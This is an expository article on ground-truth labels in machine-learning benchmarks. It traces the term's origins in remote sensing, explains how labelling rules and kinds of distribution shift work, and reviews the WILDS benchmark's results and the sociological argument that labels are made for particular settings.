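# Ground-truth labels in machine-learning benchmarks: the social settings they come from and how they fare under distribution shift

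## Labels, benchmarks and distribution shift

In machine learning, a label is the answer someone has attached to an example in a dataset, such as "toxic" for an online comment or "bone age 120 months" for an X-ray of a child's hand. Many systems learn from labeled examples, and researchers usually judge a system by how often its output matches labels it did not learn from. Researchers call the labels they treat as correct, in training or testing, "ground truth". A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring method for comparing models.

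Annotators, the paid crowdworkers or experts who label data, work in particular social settings. They grew up with one variety of English, trained in one hospital, or took their answers from a reference standard (a scale, atlas or equation) usually built on a single population. Models that score well against their labels are then used elsewhere, where they often do worse. Researchers disagree about how much to blame the model and how much the labels.

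### Where the term comes from

According to Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of "ground truth" comes from a poem of 1833, when the phrase meant simply a fundamental truth. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse found it in CIA reports on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964 and in the proceedings of a remote-sensing symposium published in 1965. In one CIA report, ground truth meant information that people had to collect on site, including hourly weather readings from the day before the flight, flash photographs of the targets, airport logs and an analysis of exposed materials.

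By about 1970, researchers at Purdue University were using such records both to train classifiers and to test them, as labels are still used today. In *Geographic Considerations in Automatic Cover Type Identification*, Hoffer and Goodrick worked with scanner readings from a 70-mile strip along an Indiana highway. They used ground truth to train a computer to recognise green vegetation, bare soil and water. All the training samples came from one small area near the northern end. They then used ground truth and aerial photographs to determine the correct answers for 89 test areas along the strip. The computer's output matched these answers on 4,982 of 5,087 units, or 97.9%.

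The computer classed some scattered points as water, and further checking found ponds and wet ditches at most of them, though they had first looked like mistakes. The readings also drifted towards the southern end, far from the training area, where more units resembled none of the three classes closely enough for the program to classify them. Hoffer and Goodrick suspected the atmosphere, the electronics, or trees that were further into leaf in the south. This is an early and mild case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

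Hoffer (1971) noted in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* that the term "ground truth" had already fallen into disfavour, partly because field records contain errors and partly because some "ground" data came from aerial photographs. Hoffer preferred "surface observations". Fifty years later, Woodhouse wants to drop "ground truth" altogether, and argues that it is only a colloquial name for what measurement theorists call an accepted reference value.

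Machine learning borrowed the term "ground truth" and uses it more loosely. Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020), in *Ground truth to fake geographies*, describe it as the set of expected outcomes, "obtained by any means", with which a model's output will be compared. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, finds several senses in current use, one of which is just whatever the labelers label. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, prefer "target labels", to avoid suggesting that the labels are objective. A clear advantage of the older practice was that if the computer reported a pond and the photograph showed none, a person could drive out and look. Many machine-learning labels can't be checked this way.

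### How people make a label

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". One example is "Guilty of doing this tbph" ("tbph" means "to be perfectly honest"), which is labelled "remorse".

The researchers first defined the task by deciding which emotions to include. They knew of no research that identified the main categories of emotion in written text, so they started from studies of video and speech, let raters in a pilot suggest additions, and avoided categories that overlapped too much. The final list includes remorse, embarrassment and amusement but not sheepishness, so a rater who thinks a comment sounds sheepish has to label it as something else.

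They then chose English comments from Reddit, whose users, they acknowledge, tend to be young and male. They kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks), removed the most offensive material, and evened out the mix of emotions using a model trained on 2,200 pilot annotations. Those earlier annotations therefore influenced which comments were later labeled.

Raters were instructed to identify the emotions the writer expressed, given a definition and a few examples of each, and to choose "neutral" if they were not certain of any. They saw the comment alone, without its author or forum, so those who labelled "Guilty of doing this" could not check what "this" was.

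Three raters then judged the emotions in each comment, and two more joined if no emotion had received at least two votes. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues defend this in a footnote, citing a study which found that the emotion judgments of Indian and American English speakers largely occupy the same dimensions. This is weak support because the study dealt with tone of voice, not internet slang, and because two groups can sort emotions along the same dimensions while disagreeing about whether a given comment is contrite or joking.

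Another rule merges the raters' judgments into one answer: the version of the dataset that later researchers use keeps only comments for which at least two raters agreed on a label. These number 54,263, or 94% of the total; three or more raters agreed for only 31%. *Performance evaluation of Reddit Comments using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the size of this version as 43,410 comments for training, 5,426 for development (tuning a model before the final test) and 5,427 for testing, which add up to 54,263. The other 3,746 comments, for which no two raters agreed on a label, are left out, so they don't affect any model's score.

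The threshold for turning several annotators' votes into one label can greatly affect a dataset. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs labeled by crowdworkers, by following its documented procedure. The new dataset had different statistical properties, mostly because of how the builders turned votes into labels.

Once a dataset is public, people who build models to match its numerical labels seldom need to know any of this. *Performance evaluation of Reddit Comments* cites the 94% as a high level of agreement among raters, which is generous given that agreement meant two votes out of three or five. The dataset summary in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) describes the raters as "82 MTurkers", workers on Amazon's online labour market, and the data as related to hate speech, but omits India.

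Together, these decisions make up the labelling rule, the convention by which an input gets its label. The definitions and the two-vote threshold are written down, but the rest is unwritten and depends on how the raters interpret what they hear.

### Training sets, test sets and accuracy

A model learns from the training set, and its builders hold back a test set to check how well it learned. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the practice as a simple trick in which researchers may do anything with the training set and then rank models on the test set. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes two of the ways the practice spread in the late 1980s. One was a repository that a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine opened in 1987. The other was a speech collection called TIMIT, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded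 when AI had a reputation for promising too much. A shared test let funders measure progress. TIMIT's sample was local, since most of its 630 speakers were employees of Texas Instruments, and 578 of the speakers were white.

The simplest score is accuracy. If the test set has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and the model answers f(xᵢ), then

accuracy = (number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

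The y in this formula is the published label, so accuracy measures agreement with whoever made the labels, under the rule they used. If the raters mistook a joke for remorse, a model is marked right for repeating their mistake and wrong for labeling the joke correctly.

A model's score also depends on how fine-grained the labels are. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a project to classify the surface of Mars. With 14 terrain types, the model reached 74% accuracy. When the researchers assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, a new model reached 92%. Five classes are easier to predict than 14, and only someone planning a rover landing can tell whether the lost distinctions mattered.

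Florian Jaton points out in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that developers still use human-made target outputs to evaluate systems that learn mostly from unlabelled data. For example, a language model may learn from raw text but be scored against a human-made answer key.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. Any labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

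P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x), how often an input of that kind gets each label. Swain was already using this identity for the Purdue classifiers in the early 1970s, in *Pattern Recognition*. A test score is a fair predictor of performance in use when both factors stay the same. In that case, in-distribution performance, the score on data like the training data, helps predict out-of-distribution performance, the score on data from a shifted source. Such sources are often domains, which are groups of examples from one hospital, country or user.

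In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. *Datasets* has a good example in the handwritten digits that the US standards institute NIST once released. The training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. The students' handwriting may look different, but a 7 is still a 7. A model may stumble over shapes it has rarely seen, and yet the right answer for each shape has not moved. (The makers of MNIST, the famous benchmark that grew out of this collection, mixed the two groups before splitting the data, which removed the shift.)

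In concept shift, also called a Y|X shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input tends to get a different label. For example, suppose a shop labels product reviews "positive" if they came with four or five stars, and later decides that only five will count. Four-star reviews then lose the "positive" label even though their text hasn't changed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, treat this kind of threshold change as a standard case. They regard concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system because the old data cannot reveal the new rule, so the model has to learn further, for instance from new labelled examples.

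The remaining kind is a change in how common each label is. P(y) changes, while P(x|y), the range of inputs that go with each label, stays the same. González and colleagues call it prior probability shift and list seven other names for it, "label shift" among them. It looks harmless, but it changes P(y|x) as well, because by Bayes' rule

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x).

Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a cough, as do 20% of people without flu. In a winter clinic where half the patients have flu, the probability that a coughing patient has it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. In summer, when 5% have flu, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), about 17%. Flu still causes coughs as often as before, and its definition has not changed. González and colleagues distinguish this from concept shift, in which P(x|y), here the probability of a cough given whether the patient has flu, changes too. The distinction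 is useful because, when only the frequency of flu changes, anyone who can estimate the new frequency can correct the old probabilities without relabelling any cases.

### Why P(y|x) differs between places

Even after accounting for differences in label frequency, P(y|x) can differ between two hospitals or two countries for three distinct reasons.

People in the two places may apply different labelling rules. The shop's new threshold is a clear example, but rules can also change without any announcement. In *The Limits of Machine Learning Models of Misinformation*, Yee (2025) argues that communities judge misinformation by their own informational standards, which change over time. A post that one community calls misinformation may therefore not count as misinformation in another, or in the same community a few years later.

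An apparent concept shift can also occur when the rule is the same everywhere but the input leaves out something that matters. Hoffer found that corn and soybeans give similar scanner readings early in the growing season and distinct ones later, so the probability that a given reading means corn depends on the date. If the dataset omits the date, there will be an apparent concept shift when a model trained on August flights is used in June, even though the definition of corn hasn't changed. The relation may be stable again if the date is added to x. An example from González and colleagues, a virus that mutates and starts to cause different symptoms, fits the same pattern if nobody has recorded the strain.

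The records themselves may also be noisier for some groups. Let q(x) be the share of patients with input x who really have a disease, m the share of true cases that the records miss, and f the share of healthy patients whom the records wrongly list as ill. The label in the dataset is then positive with probability

P(y = 1|x) = (1 − m) q(x) + f (1 − q(x)).

Suppose q(x) = 0.8 and f = 0 for two groups of patients. If the records include every case in one group but miss a quarter of the cases in the other, the recorded rates will be 0.8 and 0.6, even though the groups are equally ill and every doctor uses the same definition. The benchmark will count a model as wrong when it correctly flags an unrecorded case in the second group. Swain warned of uncertainty, "however small", about the true identity of training examples, and this uncertainty can differ between groups.

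All three situations look much the same in a table of inputs and labels, but they need very different remedies. If the rule differs, someone has to decide whose rule should apply, and the data will probably need new labels. If a variable is missing, it has to be measured. If the records are uneven, the disease has to be checked in some way that does not rely on them.

### Four views of a label

Researchers studying these failures hold four views of what a label is. The first is that the labels are sound and the models fail to generalise. This is the working assumption behind WILDS, a suite of datasets for testing models on new hospitals, countries or users. Högberg and colleagues hold the second view, that people make every ground truth for a particular setting and it is reliable only there. The third is that disagreement among annotators belongs in the label, because much of it is human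 label variation, meaning differences that are not simply mistakes. The fourth is that a label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a construct such as toxicity, wealth or disease severity that nobody observes directly, so researchers need evidence that the label corresponds to the construct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues for this view in terms of construct validity, the term psychologists use for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

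These views overlap, and a person can hold one about X-rays and another about insults. They differ on four questions. The first is whether a score falls in a new place because the inputs changed or because the labelling rule did. No single model can match two rules that give the same input different labels. The second is whether a benchmark can ever reveal a fault in its own reference values, since every score is calculated as if those values were correct. The third is whether categories and correct answers that people settled on in one country hold in another. The fourth is whether training data from more places would repair the failures, or whether somebody in each new place has to make the labels again.

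## The view that the labels are sound and the models fail to generalise

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by staining thin slices of lymph node and examining them under a microscope. Laboratories stain slides differently, so tumour tissue may look paler in one hospital's slides than in another's. As a result, a network trained on slides from a few hospitals can do badly on slides from a new one. This is covariate shift, and if most failures are of this kind, researchers can leave the labels alone and work on the models.

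*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets for studying such failures, including one built from lymph-node slides from five hospitals. A standard network correctly classified 93.2% of tissue patches from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% of those from a new hospital. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals.

Koh and colleagues know that labels contain errors. In another of their datasets, motion-activated cameras photograph wildlife in bursts. Some ecologists label a whole burst with one species, including frames taken after the animal has left, while others label each frame separately. They argue that this noise limits how high any model can score, but is equally common at cameras used in training and at new ones. If so, it isn't the reason models do worse at the new ones. The argument is strong for the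 cameras, because the researchers split them randomly between training and test sets. It is weaker when the test data come from other countries or concern other groups of people, where the labels may be noisier or follow a different rule.

### Domains and the choice of datasets

Every example in WILDS is a triple (x, y, d): an input, a label and a domain. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d over inputs and labels, and the training and test data mix the domains in different proportions:

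P_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d  and  P_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d,

where q_d^train is the domain's share of the training data and q_d^test its share of the test data.

In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in the training data. The wildlife model trains on photographs from 243 cameras and is tested on identifying the animals in photographs from 48 others. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but some may be rare. A high average can hide failure on a small group, so the researchers report the score for the worst group. Some datasets combine the two problems. A land-use model, for instance, trains on satellite images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards, and its score is its accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

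These formulas do not require the domains to share one P(y|x), so they cover concept shift as well as covariate shift. Koh and colleagues introduce the preference for shifts that a better model could handle when they choose datasets, using three criteria.

The shift had to substantially reduce the performance of standard models. It also had to resemble one that arises in real use, which the researchers judged with specialists in each field. Many earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts, such as recolouring handwritten digits or training models on cartoons and testing them on photographs, and a model that copes with these may still fail on natural ones. Finally, the dataset had to offer "potential leverage", meaning that a model could learn to cope with the shift from something in the training data. Usually the training data included examples from many domains and recorded the domain of each.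 A model trained on photographs from over 200 cameras could in principle learn that backgrounds vary while an impala looks much the same.

WILDS can't show how often distribution shift does harm, because its first criterion led the researchers to leave out datasets on which they found little harm. The leverage criterion also favours the robustness view. Koh and colleagues mention an abrupt change in how doctors carry out a procedure as a case where leverage would be hard to ensure. A benchmark that avoids such cases will contain mostly problems that better training might solve.

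### Who made the labels

Four of the ten datasets have labels that depend on people's opinions, possessions or use of land.

CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was toxic. "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", for example, is labelled non-toxic. Crowdworkers also recorded whether each comment mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues merged mentions of Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists into "other religions" to get a group large enough to measure. Eight identities and two labels make 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it performs worst. If the groups weren't divided by label, a model could reach equal accuracy on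 two identities by wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other. The groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not on who wrote it.

PovertyMap pairs satellite images with the wealth of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. The labels come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which households report what they own. Statisticians combine the answers into one index, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of answers that varies most between households. Koh and colleagues prefer assets to spending because assets are thought to reflect long-run well-being with less noise, and an asset index needs no correction for inflation or exchange rates. To protect privacy, the surveys shift the recorded locations by up to 2 km in urban areas and 10 km in rural ones, so an image may not be centred on its village.

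FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images from over 200 countries in 62 categories of building or land use, such as "shopping mall" and "road bridge". Koh and colleagues credit the categories to the team that built the original dataset but do not say who assigned them to the images. They note that labelling such images generally requires a site visit or an expert's judgement, and that crowdsourcing the labels is often hard.

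In the Amazon dataset, the input is the text of a product review and the label is the number of stars the reviewer gave. No annotator has to interpret the reviewer's opinion, but the label still isn't easy to predict. One reviewer, for example, complains that the colour of some shoes "fades very quickly" and gives them five stars. The reviewers are also unusually prolific, because Koh and colleagues kept only people with at least 150 reviews.

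### How much of a drop comes from the shift

The usual way to measure the harm from a shift is to test a model on new examples from its training domains, test it again on the new domains, and subtract. Koh and colleagues show that this can mislead when the new domains are harder. Their detector, which finds the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs, scored 77.1% on European fields like those it was trained on and 51.2% on fields in other continents. But farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are hard to tell apart, so a detector trained locally would struggle with those fields too.

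They conclude that researchers should measure in-distribution performance on the test distribution, keeping the test images fixed and varying the training data. Ideally they would train a second model entirely on data from the new places, but there are seldom enough labelled examples. The "mixed-to-test" comparison needs fewer. The researchers move part of the test data into the training set, replacing an equal number of old examples, and train a second model on the mixture. They then test both models on the remaining test data. For wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6% on the same photographs. This gap of 13.7 points is about half the 26 points given by simple subtraction.

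The second model may do slightly worse than a local one because it has to fit both the old and the new places, so the method can understate the harm. But if one model can do well in both, the task in the new places can be learned and the labels there are not random. This is the strongest evidence WILDS offers for attributing the failure to the model. It does not show what the first model lacked, because the added examples include the new places' labels as well as their images, and a model that can recognise where an image comes from may learn a separate labelling rule for each place.

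Among the four datasets, FMoW and PovertyMap had enough data for a mixed-to-test comparison. In CivilComments and Amazon, the individual groups and reviewers were too small, so Koh and colleagues compared the average score with the score for a badly served group. These are the results from 2021 for models with standard training:

| Dataset | What the shifted score measures | In-distribution comparison | In-distribution | Shifted |
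|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Accuracy (%) on the worst of 16 groups | Average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Amazon | Accuracy (%) for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average over all reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| FMoW | Accuracy (%) in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, the lower of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The most striking of the controlled results is the drop on FMoW, where the standard model's accuracy in Africa fell from 69.1% on images from before 2013 to 32.3% on images from 2016 onwards. In the earlier period it was more accurate in Africa than in Europe, Asia or the Americas, and in the later period it was at least 55% accurate in every other region. Africa had few training images, but so did Oceania, where the model remained most accurate. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed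 more over the period, and note that it has a different mix of land uses, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. They also checked whether a satellite sensor introduced in 2014 had caused the drop, and found no sharp break.

On PovertyMap, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth across all villages fell only from 0.82 in the training countries to 0.78 in new ones, but much of this correlation comes from distinguishing richer towns from poorer countryside. Among rural villages alone, the correlation in new countries was 0.46, against 0.60 for the model with mixed training. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line fit to the predictions would explain 21% of the variation in rural wealth for the first model and 36% for the second. Correlation would also stay the same if a model overestimated the wealth of every test village by the same amount,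 although an aid agency using a fixed poverty line would then miss many poor villages.

The Amazon gap has little to do with the reviewers being new. Even among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data, accuracy fell from 74.7% on average to 57.3% at the 10th percentile. Some of the spread is due to chance, because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. If the model had the same 71.9% chance of being right on every review, accuracy at the 10th percentile would be 65.4%. The actual figure was 53.8%, and accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Koh and colleagues suspect that some people's reviews give little indication of their star ratings. If so, no training method could reliably predict those ratings from the text.

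CivilComments has the largest gap and the weakest control. Toxic comments are a minority, so a model can miss many of them and still have high average accuracy. Koh and colleagues concede that some groups may be harder to classify than others, perhaps because annotators disagree more about comments that mention certain identities. They had too few examples to test this by training a separate model on each group.

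### Three methods for training robust models

Standard training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model f with the smallest average error on the training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. ERM ignores the domain. Koh and colleagues tried three methods that use it.

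CORAL adds a penalty when a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the output, have different averages or vary together differently across domains. If pale and dark slides produced the same range of features, the stain could no longer cause classification errors. But CORAL also penalises features that differ because the domains themselves do. For example, a region with more schools ought to produce more school-like features.

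Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find features for which the same simple classifier is best in every domain. Koh and colleagues mention that a metal roof marks a richer household in Kenya and Uganda but could mark a poorer one elsewhere. A model that relied on roofs would need a different classifier in each place, so IRM would favour signs of wealth that mean the same thing everywhere. The method assumes that such signs exist and that one rule connects them to the labels in every domain, so its training objective is close to a formal statement of the robustness view.

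Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average with the worst case:

minimise, over f, the maximum over d of the average loss in domain d.

Training gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the highest loss. This method suits subpopulation shift, where the training data include the group the model is tested on.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
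| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The methods clearly improved performance only on CivilComments, both among these datasets and the other six. The largest gain on those six was 1.8 points, from CORAL on the wildlife photographs. Even on CivilComments, the sophisticated part of the methods contributed little. Ordinary training with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments reached 69.2%, almost as good as Group DRO. CORAL and IRM trained on a sample balanced by toxicity and by whether a comment mentioned Black identity, and training on the same sample without either penalty reached 66.2%. On FMoW and PovertyMap, the researchers also searched for the best strength for the CORAL and IRM penalties, and in each case they selected the weakest setting they tested.

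Rebalancing still left harmless comments more likely to be flagged as toxic when they mentioned certain identities. A version of Group DRO that balanced only toxic against non-toxic comments wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black identity and 7% of those that mentioned Christians. Also balancing on whether comments mentioned Black identity slightly improved the results for that group, but worsened them for some other groups, including harmless comments that mentioned LGBTQ people.

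A defender of the robustness view can reply that these were early methods designed for other problems. CORAL, for example, was designed to use unlabelled data from the new domain. Koh and colleagues were optimistic for this reason, and because WILDS has far more training domains than earlier benchmarks. The reply is fair, but it is a prediction of future success. In 2021, the gaps on FMoW and PovertyMap were narrowed by adding labelled examples from the later years and the new countries.

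### Later benchmarks

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), known as WILDS 2.0, keeps the labelled data and the scores and adds large collections of unlabelled examples. This is practical because satellite images of a new country are cheap, while household surveys are expensive. It also offers a rough test of the robustness view, since P(x) in a new place can be estimated from unlabelled examples, and under pure covariate shift only P(x) changes. The methods that used the unlabelled examples had limited success. On the text datasets, for example, further pre-training of the language models on unlabelled text did not help. This doesn't prove that P(y|x) had changed too, because the methods may have used the extra data badly.

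*Wild-Time* (2022) covers change over time, with seven datasets from different fields. It also introduced a streaming evaluation for models that keep learning as new data arrive. Koh and colleagues had already identified the short time span of CivilComments as a weakness, since most of its comments were written within about a year, too short a period to show how ideas of toxicity change.

WILDS has images, text, code and molecules, but no tables of personal records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) set out to fill this gap. It argues that lenders and doctors make important decisions with tabular data, which often includes race, sex and age, but that researchers had rarely studied distribution shift in such data.

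### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Large-scale pre-training has helped on FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. Without further training, CLIP correctly classifies 18.7% of recent images in its worst region. Ordinary training on the FMoW labels raises this to 40.2%. The paper's own method reaches 42.8%, about ten points above the standard model of 2021, but a simpler penalty that keeps CLIP's features close to their original values does equally well on this dataset.

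The 2021 mixed-to-test model scored 48.6% on the same measure. It was a much older kind of network and lacked CLIP's training on web images, but half of its training images, roughly 38,000, dated from the later period. On this dataset, replacing half of the old labelled images with later ones helped more than pre-training on the web.

*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) leaves CLIP unchanged and adapts its output to each new domain using a few examples. In the worst FMoW region, this method beat the previous best of its kind by 3.1 points with a smaller version of CLIP and by 0.3 points with a larger one.

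Progress on CivilComments has been slow. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 71.8% on the worst of the 16 groups with the language model BERT and 72.1% with its successor RoBERTa, about two points above the Group DRO result of 2021. Both scores come from retraining only the network's last layer on rebalanced data. *UNMASK* also describes a technique for finding the text features that a classifier wrongly relies on. The technique recovered six of the eight WILDS identities without demographic labels, while a simple count of which words go with which label found only insults. This suggests that classifiers treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, which supports the robustness view on that point.

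The old failure to generalise is easy to reproduce. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) examines a toxicity classifier that correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments mentioning Black identity and 60.1% of those mentioning Muslims, and called the rest toxic. The purpose was to diagnose one fixed model, so these figures do not measure the best that current methods can do.

Scores for the same dataset are not always comparable. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a coarse version of CivilComments with four groups. Merging small groups tends to raise the worst-group score, because a low score on one small group is then averaged with higher scores on others.

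For PovertyMap, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same type of network as Koh and colleagues, on one of their five divisions of the countries. The correlation over all villages was 0.868 in the training countries and 0.830 in ten others, a difference of about 0.04, as in 2021. On the harder measure, the lower of the urban and rural correlations, the best result on Wizwand's leaderboard page *WILDS-PovertyMap* is 0.52, so about half of the original gap between 0.45 and 0.60 remains. For Amazon, the best 10th-percentile figure on Wizwand's *AMAZON-WILDS* is 56%, about two points above ordinary training in 2021.

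CLIP, BERT and RoBERTa all date from 2021 or earlier and are small by the standards of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do. A frontier model might well recognise that a question about bicycle licensing is harmless, but it seems less likely to work out from the text alone that a reviewer who complains about fading shoes gave them five stars.

Researchers have also begun to question how WILDS draws its domains. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides FMoW by country rather than by continent, on the grounds that continents are few and vary too much internally. A score for "Africa" averages over places with very different buildings, and could hide a worse failure in one of them. But the new division keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, so it leaves out the places with the least data, where one might expect the worst results.

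More fundamentally, some researchers in this tradition no longer assume that a single rule links content to label in all domains. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that recent studies question whether methods such as IRM reliably beat ordinary training, and suggest that the rule may vary between domains. They prove, in a simplified model, that when the rule does vary, any single predictor that just adds up evidence from content and style has some avoidable error. The minimum size of this error grows with how much the rule varies, and more data from the same domains will not remove it.

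Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each training domain. It also learns to summarise a domain's style, meaning features such as habitat or lighting that help to tell one place from another. Given unlabelled images from a new place, it measures the distance d_e between their style and that of each training domain e. It then averages the predictions of the nearest domains' classifiers, with weights proportional to exp(−d_e/τ), where the constant τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Jiang and colleagues report gains in accuracy on FMoW and on the wildlife photographs.

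LADDER needs no labels from the new place, but it assumes that places that look alike have similar rules. This is plausible for animals in two forests, but it is a stronger assumption for wealth or land use. Two countries can look much the same from the air while their people use similar buildings for different purposes, and unlabelled images would not reveal the difference.

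## The view that every ground truth is made for a setting

Sociologists who have watched computer scientists build datasets argue that people make every labelling rule for a particular purpose, and that the rule may not suit another. They would not be surprised that two countries need different rules. Jaton's *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017) draws on two years in a European image-processing laboratory and follows three young researchers there through one project.

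Saliency detection is the task of finding the parts of a photograph that first catch the eye. People disagree about what those parts are, so for years there was no agreed set of answers for ordinary photographs, and few researchers worked on the problem. In 2007 Liu and colleagues narrowed the problem to make it manageable. From about 130,000 web images, they kept 20,840 that, in their judgement, had only one salient object. Three people drew a rectangle around that object in each image. Liu and colleagues dropped the images on which the rectangles overlapped too little, had nine more people label 5,000 of the rest, and averaged the results. In effect, "saliency" now meant the object that stands out in a picture with one obvious object, and later researchers competed using that definition.

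The three researchers thought this was too simple, because most people's photographs are cluttered and full of faces. They collected 800 photographs, 632 of them with faces, and discussed leaving out photographs of famous basketball players, since a worker who recognised a player might look at that player first. Thirty paid crowdworkers drew rectangles around whatever caught their attention. The researchers kept the regions that enough workers had marked and spent a week tracing the outlines by hand. They designed their program using 250 of the images and tested it on the rest. It beat every earlier program they compared it with.

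In June 2014 a major conference rejected the researchers' paper. All three reviewers complained that the researchers had tested the program only on their own dataset. One of the researchers told Jaton that the older datasets made no sense as a test because most had ten or fewer images with faces. Jaton adds that the older programs would have beaten the new one on those datasets, though nobody ran the comparison. A year later the same work won a prize at a smaller conference, where the researchers presented the dataset as the main contribution.

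Jaton concludes, as the article's title suggests, that a program retrieves whatever targets people have defined for it, so neither of two programs built for different targets is better than the other. The reviewers' objection was still reasonable, because anyone who claims to have the best saliency detector should expect a test designed by somebody else. The researchers could have reported both scores and explained the difference.

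### From choices to "situated reliability"

Jaton calls the work of defining a problem, its inputs and its correct outputs "ground-truthing". Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, examines the same work in systems that analyse voices. One product predicts from a job candidate's voice whether they will fit into a team. To build it, somebody has to decide what fitting in means, turn that into something a computer can predict, and assume that voices reveal it. Kang concludes that this is not a feasible task for machine learning and that the product is unlikely to be as robust as its marketing suggests.

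Högberg and colleagues extend the argument to all ground truths in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Before labelling begins, someone has to choose the categories, examples, equipment, labellers and a way to settle disagreements. Often, another defensible choice would have produced different labels. A model's score measures its agreement with the labels, so it depends on those choices too. They conclude that a model is reliable only in settings that the choices suit, which they call "situated reliability". They present this as a concept rather than a quantity to calculate.

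There is, however, a simple limit on how far a score can move when only the labels change. Suppose two ground truths cover the same inputs with the same categories, but give different labels to a share δ of them. A model's answer can be right under one and wrong under the other only on those inputs, so

|accuracy₁ − accuracy₂| ≤ δ.

Two hospitals may choose different rules for labeling scans, but the choice matters much only if the rules often disagree. If they disagree on one scan in five, a model could score 90% under one rule and 70% under the other. If they disagree on one in a thousand, it hardly matters whose labels the benchmark contains. Finding out how often they disagree requires comparing the labels.

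### Instruments, experts and simulations

Högberg and colleagues sort ground truths by where they come from: instruments, experts, crowds, or synthetic data. Even labels from instruments, which look the most objective, can depend partly on when and where the instruments collected data. For example, researchers who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had spacecraft images of the spot from both before and after the impact. A recent crater in a place with no earlier image would not have counted, regardless of how it looked.

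The Mars terrain models mentioned earlier also used images from instruments. The five-class model was more accurate than the 14-class model, but confusing two types of terrain no longer counts as an error when both are in the same broad class. The five-class model could therefore score higher without being any better at telling the original types apart. If the merger put safe and dangerous ground in one class, the less accurate model would be more useful to the planners of the ExoMars rover's landing.

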